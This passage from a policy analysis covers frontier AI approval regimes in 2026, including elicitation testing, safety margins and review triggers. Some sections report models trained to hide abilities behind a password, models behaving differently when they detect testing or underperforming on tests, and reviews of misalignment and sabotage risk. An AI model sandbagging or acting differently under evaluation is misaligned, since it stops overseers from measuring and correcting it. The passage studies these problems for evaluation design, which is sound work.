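On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a different power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick notified Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* quotes the directive, which extended to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. US citizens could in theory have kept using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone, presumably because it couldn't readily check the nationality of so many users.

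Access returned 19 days later, on 1 July. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, says the restored Fable has new guardrails that limit what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models. This resembles conditional approval, except that the conditions came after the product went on sale.

OpenAI's next release followed a similar course, though the government issued no formal order. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June and said the government had asked for the restriction. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that such a process should not become the long-term default. The administration then cleared a broad launch, which took place on 9 July. Google gave the government early access to a security model later that month, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*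 (2026).

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that none of these steps alone creates a licensing regime, but that together they amount to one. After June, every developer knew what might happen if it refused a request. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner keeps the description and asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's organization opposes the administration on most matters, but the view isn't confined to the administration's opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

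The administration's legal authority to require approval is more doubtful than its practical ability to do so. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. But export controls do rest on a statute, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model may not want to challenge them in court.

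By Carpenter and Ezell's definition, approval requires both a veto and a known set of tests whose results decide the outcome. The American system has a veto of sorts but no such tests. The June action is closer to the 1906 law, which let officials remove a medicine from sale but did not require its maker to prove anything beforehand. Review of a novel model therefore depends on somebody in government noticing a danger and deciding to act.

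### Anthropic's draft bill

Several bills would replace it with something firmer. One from Senator Mark Warner would make NSA review mandatory, with penalties (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would put oversight in a civilian-led framework. In October, Politico published a confidential draft Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft follows proposals the company has promoted since June, including a compute threshold of 10^25.

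The draft would let the government block a model only in narrow circumstances. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to reach the levels of harm in California's law, which are more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people dead or seriously injured.

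Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to the department. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., who would decide whether to stop the release, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

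AI safety advocates, usually Anthropic's allies, attacked the draft. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves, without any standards or licence, and because the government would find it much harder to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite the provision on state laws because its wording was "not precise enough", but that change alone would not address the complaints about evaluators and blocking.

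The draft would affect novel models mainly through the burden of proof. Drug approval requires a company with an unfamiliar product to produce more evidence before selling it, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the product go on sale unless the government can prove a danger. The less anyone knows about a new architecture or modality, the harder that is to prove. The government would find it especially difficult to show that a danger is "imminent" if it appears only once somebody builds the right scaffold. A developer would also get a hearing before a judge, which Anthropic, by all accounts, did not get before it withdrew its models in June.

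### Objections to approval

The most familiar objection to an approval regime is delay. Epoch AI estimates that closed models have a four-month lead over open ones. A 30-day review would use up a quarter of that lead, and the 90-day review in the May draft would use up three-quarters, while open models, many of them Chinese, would face no review. The delays so far have been shorter. GPT-5.6, for example, reached the public 13 days after its preview. Carpenter and Ezell say that most of the cost of drug approval comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, and frontier developers already run many such experiments on their own models. Still, two or three cases handled at the top of government are poor evidence of how long an agency would take with dozens of models, and no published document commits officials to a standard for clearing a model.

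Critics on both the left and right object to official discretion. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release in June, or what would make a model safe enough. Conner imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or who holds back one company's model while letting a rival in which his family has invested go ahead. He would still have Congress grant the government a temporary power of this kind, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

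Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a compute or capability screen, so that developers know whether they face review. This seems right, since a developer could train a model to do well on tests it has seen, and that reason for secrecy doesn't apply to the screen. But no published screen can anticipate every new design, so a legislature that wants novel models reviewed has to give officials some discretion to call in models the screen misses. It can still require officials to give written reasons and give developers a right of appeal.

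Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The framework's history offers some grounds for concern, as industry sent back edits to a draft that the public has never seen. The incentives Carpenter and Ezell describe also have a drawback. A company that needs approval for its next model has reason to please officials in matters unrelated to safety, which gives officials influence over the company. Dividing the work among a civilian agency, outside evaluators and a court would make both kinds of influence harder to exert, though evaluators whom developers pay would have their own conflict of interest. Capture is not inevitable. European drug regulation used to be less strict than American, and Europe raised its standards when it could have kept them low to compete for business.

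The remaining objection is that approval protects companies already at the top. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies are the ones that have read the rules. Nolan reports that smaller laboratories also fear customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval over open models that were never reviewed. Publishing the framework would address Stan's complaint. The usual answer to the cost of compliance is to exempt small developers, and the framework apparently already leaves out many companies with less advanced models.

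That exemption is harder to justify for novel models than for ordinary ones. An efficient new architecture could come from a group with as few chips as RoseTTAFold's developers used. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few companies, because a regulator can watch them all. If capable models become cheap, a regulator would have to require approval from small developers too or leave their models unexamined. Public funding for the tests would spare small developers most of the expense, but it would not give the regulator enough staff to run them.

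## How hard must an evaluator try to draw out what a model can do?

Any approval decision depends on tests of what a model can do. Completing a dangerous task in a test shows that the model can do it, but failing shows much less, because a better prompt, another tool or more time to reason might have changed the result. A test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between the ability a test measures and the most that anyone could get from the same model. Nobody can measure that maximum, which depends partly on methods not yet invented.

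### How the score changes with the budget

In *More compute, more capability*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, measured how much performance on hacking tasks depends on the token budget. This budget limits how much a model can read and write in one attempt. AISI reports the results as time horizons. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours has an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

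| | 80% time horizon with 2.5 million tokens | With 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The frontier of the models tested | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

A twentyfold larger budget made the horizon six or seven times longer. If a regulator had set the danger level at eight hours, a frontier model would appear well below it when tested with the smaller budget and well above it with the larger one. AISI had earlier found that horizons measured with the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so an evaluator who used only the smaller budget would be about a year behind. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others because AISI estimated the longest task in its suite at 12 hours.

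When the token budget is small, models fail the longest tasks first. They solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. An attacker could easily afford these budgets. Running a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B for 50 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the hardware prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimates, that costs about $30, or perhaps $300 if the chips run inefficiently.

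Results differ in other subjects. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models through the same simple scaffold on five tests outside hacking. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. It was told whether each answer was right in only five of the ten attempts. The scaffold summarized earlier work when the record got too long.

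| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
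| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The last two columns overlap because repeated answers also use tokens, so they shouldn't be added together. The FrontierMath gain is weak evidence because it amounts to about one and a half problems out of only 12, and it varied widely between models. The usual budget was already large on the two software tests, so the small gains on them don't mean a small budget would have been enough.

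An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right. This scoring rule is fair for hacking but overstates the models' ability on medical questions, where they often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

An evaluator could stop raising the budget once the score levels off, and AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" on this principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives some reason to expect scores to level off, since performance did so in every generation of models it examined. But on short hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, by their fairly generous standard of at least one point per tenfold increase in budget.

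### What to settle before the test

An evaluator who chooses the settings after seeing the results can make a model look safe or dangerous. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes that evaluators register their design in advance, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Two of the paper's authors work at the European Commission's AI Office.

The most complete published example of such a design comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR (2024) wrote it for models that might do serious harm while working on their own, but most of its rules would also work for testing other dangers.

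| Setting | Published practice |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | METR improves it on one set of tasks and tests on another; McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold for every model |
| Budget | METR allows at least twice what a person's labour on the task would cost; AISI tests at several budgets |
| Number of attempts | METR repeats the tasks until the result is clearly below the danger level, or treats the model as above it |
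| Fine-tuning | METR includes it among the methods that evaluators should try |
| Effort | METR designed the whole evaluation for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month |

METR separates the tasks used to improve a scaffold from those used to test it, because a scaffold improved on the test tasks would be suited to those tasks in particular, and the score would be a poor guide to performance on others.

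The budget rule is generous. If an expert earns $100 an hour, a 20-hour task costs $2,000, so the model gets at least $4,000 of computation per attempt. That is more than ten times the higher cost estimate for AISI's 50 million tokens.

The number of attempts matters most when a result is close to the danger threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate and a model solves 14 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 21%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. With 400 runs and the same success rate, the interval narrows to between 11% and 17%. METR also asks for a statistical correction, because an evaluator who keeps testing until the result looks safe will sometimes get such a result by chance. Repeating the same 100 tasks doesn't show how the model would do on different ones.

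Some tests may find a skill only if the evaluator fine-tunes the model. *The Elicitation Game* used models that researchers had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on programming tasks in the models that were hardest to unlock. Outside evaluators often have access only to the product that customers use and cannot fine-tune it, so their results need a larger allowance for error than those of a team with access to the model's weights.

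Effort is the hardest setting to write down, because a skilled team can achieve more in a week than a careless one in a month. METR's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results on the test tasks. This is a better standard than a number of hours because it concerns what an outsider could do after release. But applying it requires judgment, so the protocol should also record who did the work, what they knew and how long they spent.

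*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarizes the checklist AISI gives its researchers. They set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material separate from the material they use for improvement, and fix obvious breakdowns before they trust a low score. They also report methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI also matches its methods to different attackers, since a novice has simple prompts and little money while a well-funded group could build an elaborate scaffold. A regulator would learn more from separate results for those two attackers than from a single score.

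### Safety margins

Even a careful test misses some of what a model can do, and people keep finding better ways to run a model after it is approved. A safety margin allows for both problems by requiring action at a warning level set below the danger level. In METR's protocol, evaluators raise the measured score to account for possible later improvements, such as further training or some months of work on scaffolds, and compare the adjusted score with the danger level.

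In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic said it would test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted upwards for better algorithms. It would set the warning level so that reaching the danger level took a further sixfold increase. In the worst case, a model is just under the warning level at one test and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next, which leaves a margin of a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

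That margin covers planned growth in training but not a good new scaffold. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. A fivefold gain on top of a fourfold increase in training gives a twentyfold increase, which is more than three times the margin.

A larger margin would cover this but would also stop more safe models. Testing with a larger token budget is often cheaper. MIRI estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times more inference compute. By that estimate, an evaluator who tests with 2.5 million tokens needs a tenfold margin to allow for a user with about 60 million. Testing with 60 million tokens would make that part of the margin unnecessary.

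A margin also works only if people can agree that a model has reached the warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated that threshold since its previous report. Outsiders can't rely much on a warning level if the company that sets it also revises it and decides when a model has reached it.

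### When companies test again

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a fixed multiple of effective compute. Later versions of their frameworks rely more on judgement.

| Company | First rule for testing again | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | 2024: after a fourfold increase, or six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation |
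| OpenAI | 2023: after every doubling of effective compute during training | 2025: for new frontier models, much more capable agents, and significant changes in how people can use a model, such as fine-tuning or public weights |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: after a sixfold increase in effective compute, and after three months of progress in fine-tuning | 2025: regularly, with an alert level meant to give warning before a model reaches the danger level |

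Effective compute is a better trigger than the raw FLOP count in the laws because it rises when algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a company's effective compute would grow fourfold in 16 months even if its training runs stayed the same size. But estimates of this growth depend on the company's own estimate of its algorithmic efficiency, which outsiders can't easily check.

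A compute multiple also misses most changes made after training. The two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 added no training compute. A rule requiring tests every three months would have caught them at the next test. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, retesting would depend on whether the company considered the change significant. None of the rules in the table sets a number for reasoning budgets, although a budget is easy to measure and AISI's results show how much it matters. A tenfold increase in the largest budget users can choose would be a reasonable trigger for retesting hosted models.

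By 2026 Anthropic was publishing periodic risk reports that cover its models as of a given date. In a June progress report, METR (2026) considers periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than testing a single model at its release. A periodic review can cover models that only employees use, as well as new scaffolds. But it may come months after a dangerous model has gone on sale, so it would supplement testing before release rather than replace it.

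The consequences of a bad result have also changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Under such a policy, a company can keep an excellent testing schedule, get a bad result and still release the model.

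### Where current tests run out

Evaluators are short of tasks that are hard enough. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, even with 2.5 million tokens. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the danger level were 24 hours, that estimate could not show whether the model had reached it. In 2024 METR said that a model scoring below one hour on its protocol was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, but that assurance doesn't apply to a model like Mythos, whose estimated time horizon is far above one hour.

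Longer tasks cost more to run. Under METR's budget rule, running 100 tasks of 20 hours each, with five attempts at each task, would cost $2 million for a single scaffold. Companies that spend far more on training can afford this, but a small developer or a public agency with dozens of models to test may not be able to. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, recommends reserving the expensive tests for models that reach a capability threshold or that a developer intends for high-risk uses. This saves money, but the cheaper first test has its own elicitation gap, so a capable model may do poorly on it and never get the expensive test. AISI is working on ways to forecast results at large budgets from cheaper runs, which would help with both the cost and the risk of missing capable models.

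A model may also notice that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk report. METR raised the same concern in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks. An authority that had to approve a model before release would not have those weeks. Some models may also do worse in a test than they could, in which case a larger budget alone won't reveal what they can do.

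METR's reviews of Anthropic are the fullest outside judgements of what all this evidence can establish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their October review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

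Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

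If a model is safe mainly because of what it can't do, the case for its safety depends on how well the tests draw out its abilities, and that case gets weaker as models improve. A regulator could use current evidence to support a provisional judgement that a particular model poses little risk, but not to certify its safety for the long term.

Giving evaluators more access has helped only partly. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the automation of research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR saw extensive private data for a later review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about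 risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. Methods for measuring hacking skill are much more developed, so a regulator could demand more of a developer when testing for it.

### After the weights are public

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can respond to a new discovery about what the model can do by lowering the reasoning budget, removing a tool, testing the model again or withdrawing it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. Once people have downloaded a model, they can improve their copies with a better scaffold or a cheap fine-tune, and the developer cannot recall the copies or undo the improvement.

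People who download a model set its reasoning budget themselves, so Caparelli Piochi would ask developers of open-weight models only to disclose the budget in the model's documentation. Ord notes that expensive inference makes free weights worth less to anyone who wants to use a model at scale, though not to someone who needs only a few dangerous answers.

METR's protocol requires any decision about releasing a model's weights to account for the fine-tuning that others might do. The safety margin for a hosted model has to last only until the next test, but once the weights are public it has to last for as long as anyone keeps a copy. An evaluator should therefore fine-tune a model before its weights are released, even if a test of the hosted version could omit this step. A regulator could reasonably approve a model for hosted use but not for the release of its weights.

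## What could trigger review instead of compute?

Careful testing helps only with the models a regime selects for review, and a compute threshold can leave out an efficient general model, a protein model or a new scaffold. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper from the US law firm Cravath, lists other ways to sort models, including by benchmark scores, revenue, user numbers, type of use and parameter count. A legislature could also let officials pick individual models, change the compute threshold over time, or require developers to report anything new.

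### Designation by an authority

The EU already has an alternative to its compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act sets out what the Commission must consider:

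- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output
- test results, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

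The Commission bases its decision on an overall assessment of these criteria, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, so a model can qualify without scoring highly on all of them. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a good candidate if the rules had applied when it came out. Its training compute was a third of the threshold, but the Commission could have cited its 671 billion parameters, its 14.8 trillion training tokens and test results comparable to GPT-4o's. The criteria on tools and autonomy would also let the Commission reconsider an old model after someone builds a better scaffold for it.

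As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model below 10^25 FLOP, and the panel does not appear to have issued an alert. The panel is still new and held only its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The main objection to designation is that somebody has to notice the model first, probably after its release. If the weights are public by then, the new duties apply to a model that nobody can withdraw. The Commission now has the means to look for candidates. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) notes that the Commission can demand documents and request corrective measures. She warns that developers still largely decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and proposes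 a public taxonomy that would make those choices visible.

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. A model that could help with a serious cyberattack might no longer meet the definition a year later, even though it would be just as dangerous.

### Measured capability

A regulator could instead test models and review those that score above a set level. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out such a method in an outside study for the Joint Research Centre. They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique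 that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. With each benchmark result written as a fraction between 0 and 1, the combined score is

2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The regulator picks a reference model and uses its score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example, though they thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

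| Model | Training FLOP | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | MATH | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (the threshold) | Not disclosed | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

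Llama 3.1 405B used more than eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. Of the two, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the European compute threshold, but only DeepSeek-V3 exceeds the capability threshold.

Critics say capability triggers are circular because a regulator has to test a model to find out whether it must be tested. The study proposes starting with a cheap test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, which most developers run anyway, would need no further testing. Other models would then take GPQA and MATH, and only those that do well enough would take the remaining tests, which include expensive ones on longer programming tasks. The percentage cutoffs are illustrative. As a rule of thumb, no benchmark in the set should cost more than $1,000 or take one skilled person more than three days.

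In the study's own data, the first step would have excluded 19 of the 33 models and passed all nine that reached the GPT-4o threshold on the combined score. So a screen that takes little effort can exclude most models below the threshold, which makes the circularity objection much weaker.

But one of the 19 was DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3 and better than V3 at mathematics. It scored badly because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test of R1 was broken and describe the exercise as a proof of concept. The mistake is easy to fix once noticed, but after a low score on a screening test, nobody may look again. A regulator should give models a generous token budget in the first test and treat unanswered questions as a sign that the test was invalid, not as a low score.

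The benchmarks also measure general ability, which is a poor guide to some dangers. Evo 2 cannot answer chemistry questions, so it could not reach 65% on MMLU-Pro and the method would never select it. A biological model needs biological tests and its own threshold. The benchmarks would need regular replacement too. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the set every six months and dropping a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum. They thought HumanEval might already have reached its limit by May 2025.

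A developer could deliberately get low scores for its model to avoid review. The study points out that customers also see the scores, so a low one is bad for business. It also proposes that the regulator's result override the developer's if the regulator gets much better performance from the model using the same method. Both safeguards work better for a company that sells access to its models than for one that keeps them for internal use.

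*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), raises a more serious problem of incentives. If discovering a dangerous capability brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for one, yet the public relies heavily on developers to find such dangers. A fixed set of compulsory tests reduces the problem but doesn't encourage anyone to look for dangers the tests don't cover.

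### Compute as protection for small models

In June 2026, Joshua Achiam argued against compute standards, while Yo Shavit defended them as protection for small models. Both have worked at OpenAI.

Shavit's point matters most to a developer deciding whether to start a project. The developer can work out in advance that a planned model will be exempt under a compute threshold. With a capability threshold, every developer has to run tests, and one whose small model proves unexpectedly capable takes on duties it had not planned for. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the related point that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers.

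But the threshold also exempts small models that are dangerous. In December, Anthropic disclosed that some frontier models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which made it harder to assume that exempt models are weak.

A much lower compute threshold for the screening test would keep most of the protection. Suppose the test applied only to models above 10^24 FLOP. Such a model costs at least $700,000 to train at the hardware prices behind Heim and Koessler's estimates. Six benchmarks at $1,000 each would add less than 1% to that, not counting staff time. Students and hobbyists would stay exempt, but DeepSeek-V3 would have to take the test. Compute would then determine only who takes a cheap test, which is close to the modest role Heim and Koessler gave it.

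### Pre-training loss as a trigger

Benchmarks become less useful over time, so some researchers prefer to measure how well a model predicts text. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity is another way to express pre-training loss. If the loss is 3 bits per token, the perplexity is 2^3, or 8, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

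Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan explains that each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it was better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A regulator could use the same kind of limit to decide when a model needs review. Such a limit would reflect gains from more efficient pre-training but not from later reinforcement learning.

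*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows how a limit on pre-training could miss differences in capability. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that such a limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

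Developers can also manipulate perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it is. They still think perplexity limits would do some good as part of a wider set of measures. That seems right for a review trigger, since the regulator could also set a benchmark threshold and review any model that crossed either one.

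### Reach

Some harms depend more on how many people use a model than on how capable it is. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. It focuses mainly on bias and misinformation. If a chatbot tends to argue against a certain policy, repeats gender stereotypes in its stories or gets climate science wrong, the effect on any one user may be slight, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion.

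Under the proposal, each company that offers a model to many people would send the regulator a monthly count of its users in the EU. The count would include registered users of a website or app, unregistered users (counted by IP address), and customers whose software calls the model directly. Only those who sent more than a minimum number of requests would be counted. The regulator would then add up the figures for each model across all companies.

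Suppose a developer has two million users on its own website and 3,000 business customers, one of which has built an app with 900,000 users. The developer can see only its own users and customers, about 2,003,000 in all. If the app's owner also reports its users, the total is 2,903,000. Röttger and colleagues expect a sensible trigger to be in the millions of users, and a sensible reporting threshold for companies to be in the thousands. Since nobody knows the current figures, they suggest collecting reports for several months before setting either threshold.

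The objection to using reach as a general trigger is that it measures use after release, so it can't support a review before release. A reach trigger would also cover popular but unremarkable models and divert officials' attention from the most dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues largely accept this. They say reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, and they offer it as one criterion among several. They defend it on the grounds that the harms they describe are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely catastrophic harms are.

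This definition of reach leaves out people who see a model's output without using the model. That keeps the count manageable, but it makes reach a poor trigger for voice cloning and deepfakes, where a few users can harm many people. A reach threshold would also miss a biological model with a few hundred expert users.

### The developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of selecting individual models to regulate. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this to cover a handful of firms, since they count five to ten American companies at the frontier.

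They model their approach on financial regulation. A drug usually doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if one of the bank's processes fails, so regulators supervise the bank. They argue that AI is more like banking because a developer keeps changing its models, the software around them and how it uses them internally.

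A developer trigger works well for scaffolds and combinations of models. Suppose a covered company runs hundreds of small models together, each trained with far less than 10^26 FLOP, and the group can do things that no single model could. A rule that applies to each model separately would exempt them all. Under the Carnegie proposal, the company's duties cover the whole system from the start. They also cover dangers that don't come from any model, such as an employee who sabotages security or a spy who steals an algorithm.

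A company could try to avoid review by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the common-control tests in American banking law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such attempts would be obvious in an industry with so few large firms.

The more important objection is that a small firm with a new design would be exempt. If a new architecture improved on the transformer by as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor, matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP might take 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That much compute costs about $900,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. Even if salaries and failed experiments cost fifty times that, the firm would spend less than 5% of the $1 billion trigger.

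Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They argue that the largest developers would still need special oversight in that case, and that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. These points are a good reason to have a developer trigger but not to rely on it alone. They also discuss a mixed version, which covers a company if it spends enough or has trained a single model above a compute threshold. That version could use a capability score instead of compute, which would cover a small firm with a highly capable model once the firm had tested it.

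For a company that has raised billions of dollars but sells nothing yet, research spending is a better test than the revenue test in the American state laws. But revenue is easier to check, because companies already have to account for it, whereas it is debatable which salaries and chips count as "research on broadly capable AI".

A related proposal would create a self-regulatory organization, an industry body whose rules have the force of law. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering one for AI. In the design Lawfare describes, the rules would bind every frontier developer, and a developer could appeal first to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Lawmakers would still have to choose a trigger, because the law would have to define which developers count as frontier developers.

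### Lines that move

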